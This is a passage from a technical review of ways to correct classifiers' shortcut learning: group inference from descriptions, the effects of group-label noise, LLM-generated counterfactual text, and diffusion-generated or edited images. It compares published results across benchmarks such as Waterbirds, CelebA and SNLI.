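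The largest gains are on medical images, where radiology reports replace the captions. On VinDr, a set of mammograms where calcifications are the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 45.6% with ordinary training, 68.1% with last-layer retraining and 82.5% with LADDER. Ghosh and colleagues report LADDER's gain over last-layer retraining as 21.1%, which is a relative improvement equal to 14.4 percentage points. More importantly, the worst group is patients with an abnormality but no calcifications. A model that classifies more patients as abnormal will score higher on that group, and the main results do not give the accuracy for healthy patients. The system is also not fully automatic in this setting, since clinicians are meant to check the hypotheses before anyone acts on them.

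### Comparison with other sources of groups

The next table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, using inferred and true group labels. It also includes Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a classifier and then retrains with more weight on the examples the first classifier got wrong. JTT uses no descriptions, so it gives a rough idea of what upweighting mistakes can achieve alone.

| Study | Test set | ERM | JTT | Groups from a description | Group DRO, true groups |
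|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Waterbirds | 62.6 | 83.8 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| | CelebA | 47.7 | 81.5 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Setlur and colleagues | Waterbirds | 70.7 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| | CelebA | 54.8 | 82.5 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| | CivilComments | 61.4 | 72.7 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| | MNLI | 67.3 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Waterbirds | 62.6 | 83.8 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| | CelebA | 47.7 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
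| Jiang and colleagues | Waterbirds | 58.4 | – | 86.5 | 87.4 |
| | CelebA | 23.9 | – | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Waterbirds | 69.1 | 84.5 | 91.4 | 87.1 |
| | CelebA | 62.2 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 88.1 |

Only comparisons within a row are reliable. Setlur and colleagues describe their CelebA task as predicting gender with hair color as the spurious feature, which reverses the usual task, and Jiang and colleagues report ERM figures for ordinary prompt tuning. LADDER, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, outperforms group DRO, but it also uses several final layers and a rule for choosing among them, so the improvement may not come from better groups.

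In every row, groups inferred from a description score within 3 points of true groups or higher. They beat JTT by about 2 to 9 points, which suggests that a description does more than select hard examples. But JTT isn't the strongest method without descriptions. Kim and colleagues list 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA for Correct-n-Contrast. Like JTT, Correct-n-Contrast starts from a classifier's mistakes and needs true group labels in the validation set, but it trains the features to be similar within a class. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, which uses no group labels. Descriptions therefore beat the best alternatives on these image sets by about 2 points.

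### What labeling errors do

The labels in these experiments contain many errors, and small error rates matter more than one might expect when the minority is rare. Take a class of 2,000 waterbirds, of which 5% are on land. Suppose the labeler marks 90% of the birds on land as such (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the birds on water unmarked (its specificity). It then marks 90 of the 100 birds on land, but also 95 of the 1,900 on water. The share of marked birds that are really on land is

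$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} = \frac{90}{185} \approx 49\%$$

These rates are close to those of a real labeler. In the Waterbirds experiment by Setlur and colleagues, CLIP correctly identified 90.6% of the backgrounds in the worst group and 96.3% on average.

**Balanced retraining** gives the marked and unmarked images equal total weight. With perfect labels, half the weight in the class would fall on birds on land. With these labels, birds on land make up 49% of the marked group and 0.6% of the unmarked group (10 of 1,815), so their share of the weight is the average, about 25%. This is five times the original 5%, but three quarters of the weight still falls on birds on water, so a classifier can still benefit from using the water background.

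Group DRO can weight the groups unequally. Suppose the classifier gets 60% of the birds on land wrong and 2% of those on water. If the labeler's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the error rate is about 30% in the marked group and 2% in the unmarked one, so Group DRO moves weight to the marked group. If all the weight went there, about 49% of it would fall on birds on land, close to an even split. The labeler's errors weaken the correction but don't reverse it, because the marked group keeps the higher error rate until the classifier does equally well on both backgrounds.

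Errors in the inferred labels also distort measured accuracy. In the same example, worst-group accuracy measured with those labels would be 70%, when the true figure is 40%. The same problem could affect an experiment in which Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4V, a vision-language model, mark chest drains in 2,400 X-rays. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.8% to 68.6%, but GPT-4V's labels also defined the test groups, because no public labels exist.

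Setlur and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the worst-group error is at most the labeler's error rate plus a term that shrinks with more training data. The labeler in the example has an error rate of only 5% over all images, but 51% of the images it marks are marked incorrectly. The bound has no term for the size of the smallest group, so it may be too optimistic when a group is rare.

In most experiments, moderate noise in the group labels is tolerable. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, assigned wrong group labels to between 1% and 50% of the examples in four datasets. Group DRO and balanced sampling performed worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but both still beat ordinary training. In one comparison, accuracy in the worse of two subgroups was 70.5% with ordinary training, 77.9% with correct labels and 74.1% with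 half the labels wrong.

They also calculated how close reweighting can bring the training data to data without the spurious correlation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.527 before reweighting and 0.113 after reweighting with exact labels. With half the labels wrong, it was 0.118 for the best weights group DRO could choose and 0.189 for balanced sampling, which fits the example above. However, group DRO does not necessarily find those weights, and the minority made up 12.5% of each class in their data, not 5%.

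Yang and colleagues measured the quality of their inferred labels directly. On Waterbirds, average precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) was 76.3% and average recall (the share of true members that the method finds) was 83.9%. Worst-group accuracy with these labels was only 1.1 points lower than with true labels. On a set of colored digits, the labels were better, with 87.0% precision and 96.9% recall, but the gap in worst-group accuracy was 5.4 points. So the average quality of the labels does not predict how much their errors reduce worst-group accuracy.

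*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation* (2024) studies how errors in group labels affect last-layer retraining. As the errors increased, upweighting the small groups and discarding examples from the large ones lost accuracy at a similar rate, but discarding made the results vary more between runs. With only 5% of the group labels wrong, a method that used no group labels could do better than methods that relied on the noisy ones.

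A real labeler is also more likely to mislabel images such as the duck on grass, whereas the example assumes that errors are random. When that happens, balanced retraining gives the image about half its normal weight, although it is one of the few that could teach the classifier to ignore the background.

### Groups that do not match the cause

Accurate labels for the wrong attribute can do more harm than noisy labels for the right one. Alloula and colleagues cite a chest X-ray classifier that was less accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help, because the classifier relied on chest drains and heart monitor wires, which appeared at different rates in men and women. In their own experiments, they set up an attribute whose groups differed in accuracy because of another feature. Grouping by that attribute made the model worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments.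 Random groups usually made it worse too, so splitting the data into groups is not enough to improve robustness.

This is a problem for generated descriptions because they detect gaps in accuracy. The Bias-to-Text score is high for any word that matches the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones, whether or not the classifier uses the feature the word describes. In the X-ray case, "woman" or "man" could score high.

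A description can also pick out images whose labels are wrong. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues' method produced the keyword "bee" for the class "fly" because some images labeled "fly" show bees. Group DRO would perform poorly with such a group. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) includes an experiment with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, in which 20% of the class labels in one large group are wrong. The model could not fit the wrong labels, so the loss on that group stayed high, and group DRO trained only on that group and neglected the small one.

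Some newer systems find groups without describing them in words. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses an image-generating model to break images into concepts, derives labels for the spurious feature from those concepts, and then applies group DRO. CHORD, the method in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026), collects proposals from several sources for splitting a class and tests each split on the model that needs correcting. This test could in principle reject a split by sex when the classifier relies on drains, but users would have no written description to read and challenge.

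## Counterfactual text written by language models

Reweighting by group label changes how much each training example counts, but it does not add examples. If only a handful of sentence pairs contain "never" without being contradictions, reweighting can only give those few more weight. A language model can write more such pairs by making counterfactual edits to existing examples. A counterfactual edit is a minimal change that alters one named property and leaves the rest as it was. Researchers call a training set with such edits counterfactually augmented data.

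### Two ways to break a correlation

Ravuru and Srivastava report that "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86 in MNLI. For example, the hypothesis "She never drinks coffee" contradicts the premise "She drinks coffee every morning".

A label-flipping edit changes the meaning and the label but keeps the cue. If the premise becomes "She has refused coffee all her life", it implies the hypothesis, so the data now includes a pair that contains "never" and is labeled implication. A cue-removing edit takes out "never" and keeps the label. If the hypothesis becomes "She drinks only tea", it still contradicts the original premise, but a model has to recognize the contradiction without a negation word.

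To count the effect on the data, suppose there are 200 pairs, half of which contain "never", and only two labels, contradiction and other. The table compares the number of contradictions with the number of others.

| Training data | With "never" | Without "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 70 : 30 | 30 : 70 |
| Plus 40 label-flipping edits | 70 : 70 | 30 : 70 |
| Plus 40 cue-removing edits as well | 70 : 70 | 70 : 70 |

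The label-flipping edits all start from contradictions and add 40 pairs to the other class, so pairs with "never" are then evenly split. A pair without the word is still more likely to belong to the other class. The cue-removing edits add contradictions that lack the word, which removes the rest of the correlation. If the cue is rare and the classes are balanced, pairs without it are close to evenly split from the start, and label-flipping edits are nearly enough by themselves.

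### Edits by crowdworkers

The method began in 2020, when Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowdworkers edit film reviews from the IMDB dataset and sentence pairs from SNLI so that their labels flipped. SNLI is an older dataset similar to MNLI, with photo captions as premises. The workers did not need to know about any shortcut. They changed what the new label required, so the text they left alone, including any spurious cue, appeared with both labels.

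Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that counterfactual augmentation removes information the model needs. In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman whose two children are eating a pizza, and the edit changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to check only the verb, and it will then miss the contradiction when the hypothesis mentions three children.

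They demonstrate the problem in a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has robust features that the editor changes, robust features that the editor leaves alone, and spurious features, with means $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_s$ for the positive class. On average, an original and its edited copy look like this:

$$\text{original, label } y:\ (y\mu_1,\ y\mu_2,\ y\mu_s) \qquad \text{edit, label } {-y}:\ (-y\mu_1,\ y\mu_2,\ y\mu_s)$$

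The edited features change sign with the label. The spurious features and the unedited robust features stay the same when the label flips, so neither set correlates with it any longer, and the trained model gives both a weight of zero. Ignoring the spurious features is intended, but the model also loses the unedited robust ones. Joshi and He put the break-even point at about 77% of the robust signal, measured by the squared length of the mean vector. Edits that cover a third of the signal would therefore make the model perform worse than no edits would.

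To test this on real data, they sorted the crowdworkers' SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original examples and their 700 edits. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on test edits of each type.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
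| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Models trained on phrase swaps, the broadest type of edit, never fell more than about 3 points below the baseline. The objection was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where models trained on word swaps beat the baseline on all five types of edit. In that experiment only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the ordinary examples may have kept the models using the features that the edits left out.

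The crowdworkers' edits also strengthened shortcuts that were already in the data. Nobody had aimed the edits at the negation shortcut, but they raised the share of contradictions among hypotheses with "no" or "not", presumably because inserting "not" is the quickest way to write a contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

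Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that human edits gave no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. If an edit takes a worker as long as writing a new example, there is little reason to pay for edits. Huang and colleagues suggested that experts could guide workers towards specific shortcuts. Joshi and He proposed having generative models write more varied edits and crowdworkers label them. In more recent systems, language models do nearly all of this work.

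### Editing the premise under a fixed hypothesis

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, keeps the hypothesis fixed, so his edits cannot add negation words to it. SNLI's shortcuts are concentrated in the hypothesis. A model given only the hypotheses predicts 61.6% of the labels correctly, against 33.3% by chance.

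His pipeline begins by scoring each two-word phrase $w$ for each label $l$:

$$\text{score}(w, l) = \log\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}$$

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores about 8. "In the" is far more common, but only 42% of hypotheses containing it are contradictions, so it scores about 2. An older version of the measure, which uses the count without a logarithm, ranks "in the" first. The high-scoring phrases point to habits simple enough to describe in a sentence. Annotators negated the premise to write a contradiction, generalized it to write an implication ("an animal is outside"), and invented a purpose to write a neutral pair ("practicing for").

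For pairs that contain one of the top 20 phrases, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini rewrites the premise so that the same hypothesis gets a different label. For example, given the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed a premise about two boys on a trampoline so that they were indoors. Implications become contradictions, contradictions become implications, and neutral pairs are split evenly between the two. Two language models, gpt-5-mini itself and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then check that the edit is small, natural and correctly labeled, and the pipeline discards it unless both approve. Only Gemini's check is independent of the model that wrote the edit.

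The result is 14,631 originals and the same number of edits. Román Jaimes used them to further train ELECTRA-Small, a small text model, either alone or mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs that he redrew for each pass over the data. The last column of the table gives consistency, the share of original-and-edit pairs in which the model labels both correctly.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on new edited pairs | Consistency |
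|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then edited pairs only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then edited and ordinary pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary data preserved most of the accuracy on SNLI without reducing the gain on edited pairs. Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss from training on the edited set alone to forgetting, but the balance of labels may also contribute. His edits never produce a neutral pair, so only a sixth of the edited set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. Such a model may learn to predict "neutral" too rarely.

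The 17.5-point gain in consistency is harder to interpret. The test pairs come from the same generator, prompts and judges as the training pairs, so some of the gain may come from the model having learned how gpt-5-mini rewrites captions. His results include no outside test such as HANS, and no control that edits pairs without the biased phrases. Such a control would show whether it mattered that the pipeline had found the right phrases.

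### Rewriting a whole text through triples

Minimal edits keep most of the original wording, which limits their variety. In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) drop that restriction and try to correct several biases in one rewrite, using a four-step system.

1. GPT-4o-mini breaks the text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh).
2. Five trained classifiers each list the five words that most affect their prediction. Words that a majority of them list count as "principal", meaning that they determine the label. The other listed words count as spurious.
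3. The language model changes the triples with principal words to fit a new label and keeps the triples with spurious words. The system also shuffles the remaining triples, deletes a few, and swaps gendered words.
4. The language model writes a new text from these triples.

The vote can catch a shortcut that only one model uses. In a favorable review of a Nancy Drew film, BERT ranked "Nancy" as the most important word, while two other models ranked "enjoyed" highest. But a shortcut that most models share would win the vote and count as principal. In Ravuru and Srivastava's test, for example, BERT and RoBERTa shared at least five cues. The system could then change such a cue together with the label, which would strengthen the correlation between them.

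The words to keep can also include real evidence. In one example, a review complains of a "screwed up" timeline and calls the film worth watching but not great. The rewritten version calls the film great, keeps the complaint about the timeline, and carries a positive label. A person might write such a review, but many examples like it would teach a classifier that complaints about the plot do not matter, so Joshi and He's objection applies here too.

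The table compares BERT's accuracy, in percent, after training with CoBA, AutoCAD (an earlier system for label-flipping edits), or AugGPT (which paraphrases examples without changing their labels). The human-edited test sets come from Kaushik and colleagues.

| Added data | IMDB | SNLI | MNLI | IMDB, human-edited | SNLI, human-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 52.3 | 70.2 |
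| AugGPT | 92.2 | 90.3 | 88.7 | – | – |
| AutoCAD | 92.8 | 88.0 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 75.6 |
| CoBA | 95.4 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 75.8 |

Without augmentation, BERT's accuracy on the edited film reviews was close to chance, and either kind of label-flipping data raised it by about 34 points. CoBA's triples and voting added only about 1 point over AutoCAD. On ordinary SNLI and MNLI, paraphrases alone gave most or all of the improvement. Jin and colleagues use the human-edited sets to show that the benefit comes from weaker spurious correlations and not just from more data, but they do not report AugGPT's results on those sets. When they trained on IMDB and tested on shorter film reviews from another dataset, AugGPT and CoBA scored almost the same (83.0 and 83.2, where chance is 50).

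To reduce gender bias, they added a list of gendered words to the spurious words and trained BERT further on the rewritten reviews. Its score on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, fell from 58.6 to 51.4, where 50 means no preference for the stereotype. However, correcting gender bias alongside other biases lowered accuracy on IMDB. Rewriting through triples with shuffling gave 95.7% accuracy without gender swaps and 95.4% with them. Without shuffling, accuracy was 94.9% without gender swaps and 92.9% with them.

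### Generating examples from a description of the errors

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) starts from a classifier's mistakes, whereas Román Jaimes and CoBA start from words. It groups the validation examples of each class by meaning and keeps the groups in which the classifier makes more errors than usual. GPT-3.5 writes a sentence describing what the examples in a group have in common, and a second model, Mixtral, checks which examples fit the description. GPT-3.5 then revises the description until it fits more than 80% of the group and less than 20% of the examples outside it, or until five rounds have passed.

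One group in AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, contained technology stories about court rulings and telephone regulation. The group's final description was about legal and regulatory issues in the internet and technology sectors. GPT-3.5 then used this description and the original examples to write new articles, each of which received the group's label.

Although these examples are new rather than edited, they can weaken a shortcut for the same reason. If the classifier has learned that words about courts and regulators indicate some topic other than technology, technology articles with those words are counterexamples. But like Bias-to-Text, the system does not check whether the classifier uses such a cue.

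Menon and Srivastava's main control is a better test of whether the description matters. They had the same model generate the same number of texts from the group's examples, but without a description. The table shows the percent accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after they added 1,000 generated texts. TREC is a set of questions sorted by type, and the Covid tweets are sorted by sentiment.

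| Basis of the generated texts | TREC | AG News | Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated texts | 58.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Examples only | 78.0 | 80.7 | 48.1 |
| Examples and first description | 79.0 | 81.0 | 48.6 |
| Examples and revised description | 79.2 | 83.4 | 49.1 |

Most of the improvement came even without a description. The original training sets had only 1,500 to 4,000 examples, so another 1,000 would help with or without one. The revised description added 1.2 points on TREC, 2.8 on AG News and 1.0 on the tweets. Only the AG News difference was statistically significant by itself.

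Error rates within the problem groups show more clearly that a description has to be precise. For the tweets, the median error rate in these groups was 72.7% before the correction. It fell to 31.0% with examples only, 40.9% with the first description and 27.8% with the revised one. The first description was loose, and using it left more errors than using examples alone.

Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to choose real examples for people to label. This worked better than choosing at random. But choosing the examples the classifier was least confident about, which needs no description, mostly worked even better, especially when they added few examples.

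### Wrong labels and traces of the generator

A language model may edit a text without making it fit the new label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a study of automatic edits to film reviews, gives examples from earlier systems. One system replaced "unfortunately" with "luckily" in a sentence that called a film good enough, but the sentence remained positive. Another deleted "racism" from a claim about what a film had tried to show, which left a broken sentence with no clear label.

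Counting labels does not reveal such errors. If 10 of the 40 label-flipping edits in the "never" example had failed, the data would still show 70 contradictions and 70 others, but 80 of the pairs would really be contradictions. A classifier would learn from the ten mislabeled pairs to reject true contradictions that contain "never". Román Jaimes reports that "nobody is" goes with contradiction in exactly 50% of his edited test set, but his procedure guarantees this figure whether or not the new labels are right.

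Wrong labels may explain the worst result in the DISCERN experiments. RoBERTa's accuracy on the Covid tweets fell from 55.1% before correction to 51.8% with 500 generated tweets and 47.6% with 1,000. One description for this dataset concerned efforts to combat price gouging but did not specify the sentiment, and the prompt for generating new texts did not state the label either. An angry tweet and an approving one could both fit the description and receive the same label. Tweets generated without a description lowered accuracy even further, to 46.5%, so the description was not the only problem.

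Checks on the label reduce this risk. In Ravuru and Srivastava's test of reliance, code confirms that each edit has removed the cue, and a second language model checks that the edit has kept the meaning. If an edit fails, the generator tries again with an explanation of what went wrong. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively evaluate the accuracy of their rewrites, and that reducing a text to triples may introduce new spurious patterns.

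Even careful judges' labels depend on the convention they follow. Román Jaimes tells his judges to assume that anything the premise does not mention is absent from the scene. This suits SNLI, where the premise describes a photograph. Labels based on this assumption would be wrong in a task where a premise about a boy on a bench leaves open whether a dog is nearby.

Generated text also has stylistic patterns, which become a new shortcut if they correlate with a label. In Román Jaimes's data, every premise that gpt-5-mini rewrote belongs to an example labeled implication or contradiction. A classifier that recognizes the model's phrasing can therefore rule out "neutral", which would help on his test set because he built it the same way. DISCERN generates texts only for groups with many errors, so the generator's style will correlate with those groups' classes.

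One can test for this by training a classifier on the premises alone, as Román Jaimes did with the hypotheses. If it predicts the labels of edited pairs better than chance, the edits have left a cue. The model's style would be less predictive of the label if the same model also rewrote examples of every label, including neutral ones, without changing their labels. Edits that remove cues can serve this purpose too, since they also keep the label.

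## Images generated or edited to break a described correlation

A text counterexample needs only a few changed words, but turning a gull at sea into a gull in a forest means replacing most of the picture, which image generators can do. Most of the systems described here use Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture from random noise by removing the noise step by step, guided by a written prompt.

There are three main ways to turn a phrase such as "waterbird in a forest" into training images. The simplest is to prompt an image generator with the phrase and label the results "waterbird", but these images may look quite different from the rest of the dataset. Another is to edit a real photograph, replacing the lake with a forest, ideally without changing the bird. The third is to adapt the generation process to the dataset first, so that the new images resemble the existing ones. Textual inversion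 does this by learning a new vector for one word of the prompt from a few example images, while the generator stays fixed.

### ASPIRE

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *ASPIRE*, a different team from the one behind LADDER, combine editing with a fitted generator.

1. They train an ordinary classifier and take a random sample of the training images it gets right, since these are likely to contain the shortcut.
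2. A captioning model describes each image. GPT-4 then lists the background, a contrasting background, and the foreground objects other than the class itself. For a dog sled in the snow, it might list a man, dogs, snow and, as the contrast, a desert.
3. Image editors remove one object at a time or replace the background. If the classifier gets the edited picture wrong, the system records the feature as a possible shortcut and keeps the picture.
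4. For each class, the system takes the three features that most often cause such errors and fits Stable Diffusion to the edited pictures by textual inversion.
5. The fitted generator makes new images, which go into the training data.

Step 3 tests which features the classifier uses, whereas Bias-to-Text only looks for words associated with the classifier's mistakes. The features found in Step 3 include the known shortcuts: lakes and beaches for waterbirds, forests for landbirds, and "woman" for blond hair.

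The table shows how many points the generated images added to worst-group accuracy under nine training methods. The accuracy without those images is in parentheses. In SpuCo Dogs, small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs outdoors. Hard ImageNet has 15 ImageNet classes with strong shortcuts.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Dogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.3 (74.4) | 7.1 (43.4) | 9.3 (42.3) | 37.5 (12.6) |
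| DivDis (picks among classifiers that disagree) | 1.6 (85.6) | 2.4 (55.0) | 4.3 (39.3) | 20.0 (15.5) |
| MaskTune (hides the regions the model used most) | 3.6 (78.0) | 3.3 (77.9) | 5.9 (31.6) | 8.0 (33.0) |
| Learning from Failure (upweights hard examples) | 5.2 (78.0) | 4.5 (77.2) | 5.2 (70.2) | 5.0 (58.8) |
| Last-layer retraining | 3.6 (81.7) | 5.0 (80.5) | 5.4 (78.8) | 4.2 (33.3) |
| JTT | 3.5 (86.7) | 4.6 (81.1) | 2.5 (73.0) | 1.7 (63.5) |
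| Correct-n-Contrast | 2.1 (88.7) | 1.8 (88.1) | 3.1 (73.7) | 5.4 (60.5) |
| Subset with equal groups | 1.8 (88.9) | 2.4 (86.2) | 3.3 (74.2) | 4.4 (62.3) |
| Group DRO | 1.4 (91.4) | 1.2 (88.9) | 3.3 (75.4) | 1.8 (65.6) |

The paper reports gains of 1 to 38 points, but the two largest are both on Hard ImageNet. The other 34 gains are between 1.2 and 9.3 points, and the median of all 36 is 3.9. Hard ImageNet has no training images without the shortcuts, so generated images without them can help most there. It also received many more generated images, about 19,000 (as many as its real images), compared with about 240 for Waterbirds. The gains are smallest for group DRO, which already corrects much of the problem.

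Some of the improvement comes from having more images. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues tried two older ways of adding generated images, neither of which targets a shortcut. The first lowered worst-group accuracy in all 36 cases, which they attribute to generated images that repeat the correlation in the data. The second raised it in 35 of the 36, and ASPIRE's median advantage over it was 2.2 points. With ordinary training on Hard ImageNet, the second method raised accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 37.5 for ASPIRE.

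The generated images are also a weak correction by themselves. With ordinary training, they brought worst-group accuracy on CelebA to only 50.5%, far below what group DRO achieved without them. On Waterbirds, they raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points but lowered average accuracy from 96.9% to 89.6%.

### Rare backgrounds and new settings

Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, generate images directly from text. They ask ChatGPT which backgrounds are uncommon for each ImageNet class. For sea lions, the suggestions included deserts, rain forests and caves. They then collect images that a classifier gets wrong, set half aside for testing, and use CLIP to match each remaining image to one of the suggested backgrounds. They put the most frequent matches into prompts for Stable Diffusion and train the classifier's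 final layer on the real and generated images together.

The test half contains only mistakes, so accuracy on it starts at zero. For ResNet-152, a large image network, accuracy rose to 28.2% when the prompts named a background and to 8.8% in a control where they gave only the class name. For a network trained with a method called SwAV, the figures were 12.7% and 6.2%. Naming a background therefore helped, but some of the corrected mistakes needed only extra images or a refitted layer, so Chegini and Feizi are wrong to attribute all of them to wrong background associations. The improvement of about 21% in their abstract also does not hold for every model they tested.

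CLIP has to choose one of the uncommon backgrounds even when a mistake has nothing to do with the background. Their example description for tench is "in a hand", which they call rare in the training data, although Kirichenko and colleagues cite it as typical of ImageNet. A control with backgrounds drawn at random from ChatGPT's list would show whether it matters that the descriptions come from the model's failures. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since images based on one ResNet's mistakes corrected about three quarters as many errors in other ResNets as images based on those ResNets' own mistakes.

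*Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALIA, a method that edits real photographs. A captioning model describes a set of images, and GPT-4 summarizes the captions into a list of settings that doesn't mention the class. A diffusion model then edits training images to fit these settings. A CLIP filter discards obvious failures, and a second filter discards edits that a classifier trained on the original data classifies with confidence.

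The second filter could discard the images needed to correct a shortcut. If a classifier relies on the background, it may confidently classify a well-edited image of a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, and the filter would then remove that image. ASPIRE instead keeps edited images that the classifier gets wrong.

ALIA's published results are provisional. Dunlap and colleagues announced on the project's code page that they were rerunning experiments because of a bug in how they saved models. In the new runs, traditional augmentation did better than ALIA on a bird species dataset, and direct generation from text did better than ALIA on an aircraft dataset with one type of network. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) objects that ALIA does not account for where the model fails and does not revise its prompts based on the generated images.

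### Newer generators and a comparison with relabeling

*SAGE* (2026) makes targeted images without any description. It clusters the training images of each class by their CLIP vectors, learns a new prompt word for each cluster, and generates more images for the small clusters. It also generates a set with equal numbers of images for each cluster and retrains the last layer on it.

Its main control adds the same number of images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion prompted with only the class name. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after ordinary training, and each figure comes from a single run.

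| Test set | Real images only | Plus generic images | Plus targeted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2 | 70.5 | 77.5 |
| CelebA | 44.6 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| MetaShift | 64.2 | 65.6 | 70.3 |

The targeted images raised the score by 4 to 6 points, while the generic ones hardly helped. Most of the final score came from retraining the last layer on generated images, which reached up to 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA even when the earlier training used no generated images.

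The next table uses the figures *SAGE* lists for systems of this kind. Clustered DreamBooth, from *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025), fits a separate generator to each cluster of images within a group, because a single generator produced too narrow a range of people. *DDB* (2025) combines textual inversion with a segmentation model that finds regions from a written description.

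| Method | Group labels or balanced validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE, ordinary training | no | 78.7 | 50.5 |
| SAGE | no | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| ASPIRE, last-layer retraining | yes | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | yes | 88.1 | 84.1 |
| DDB | yes | 93.0 | 85.8 |
| Last-layer retraining, no generated images | yes | 92.9 | 88.3 |

So far, generating images has shown no clear advantage over making better use of real images on these two test sets. Last-layer retraining on real images matches DDB on Waterbirds and beats every generator on CelebA. Groups inferred from generated descriptions mostly did better there too, without an image generator. But both test sets contain some counterexamples that reweighting can use. The case for generated images is stronger when there are none, as in Hard ImageNet.

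### When the edit changes the object

An edit meant to remove a shortcut can also remove the labeled object. In an example from Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, the system was supposed to remove a person but also removed the person's spectacles. Hard ImageNet includes sunglasses, seat belts and swimming caps, so this failure could produce a picture labeled "sunglasses" with no sunglasses in it. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues also found that a large change of background, such as from outdoors to indoors, sometimes changed the foreground object.

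ASPIRE's test cannot distinguish these failures from successes. The classifier will make a mistake if the editor removes a shortcut it relies on or damages the object, and the system keeps the picture in both cases. One control would be to replace a lake with another lake. If the classifier still changes its answer, damage from editing is probably responsible.

In portraits, the object and the shortcut can be harder to separate. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some fast editing methods change hair color and gender together. If an edit meant to turn a blond woman into a blond man also darkens the hair, the new picture has the wrong label and strengthens the CelebA correlation.

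Someone therefore has to check the edits. In *EditInspector* (2025), a benchmark for judging edited images, GPT-4o was the most accurate of the models compared at detecting artifacts, at 65.7%. A model with that accuracy would make a poor filter, though newer models may do better. The system in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* uses a teacher to judge each edit. It outperformed other correction methods on five datasets, and nobody had to name the shortcut in advance.

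### When generated images carry a signature

Generated images, like generated text, can create a new shortcut even when they are correct. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) cites evidence that diffusion models leave detectable fingerprints in their images. These fingerprints matter most when generated images fill only the gaps in the data.

Take 1,000 real photographs with the 95% correlation, and add 900 generated ones in one of two ways:

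| Group | Real | Generated to fill the gaps | Generated equally |
|---|---|---|---|
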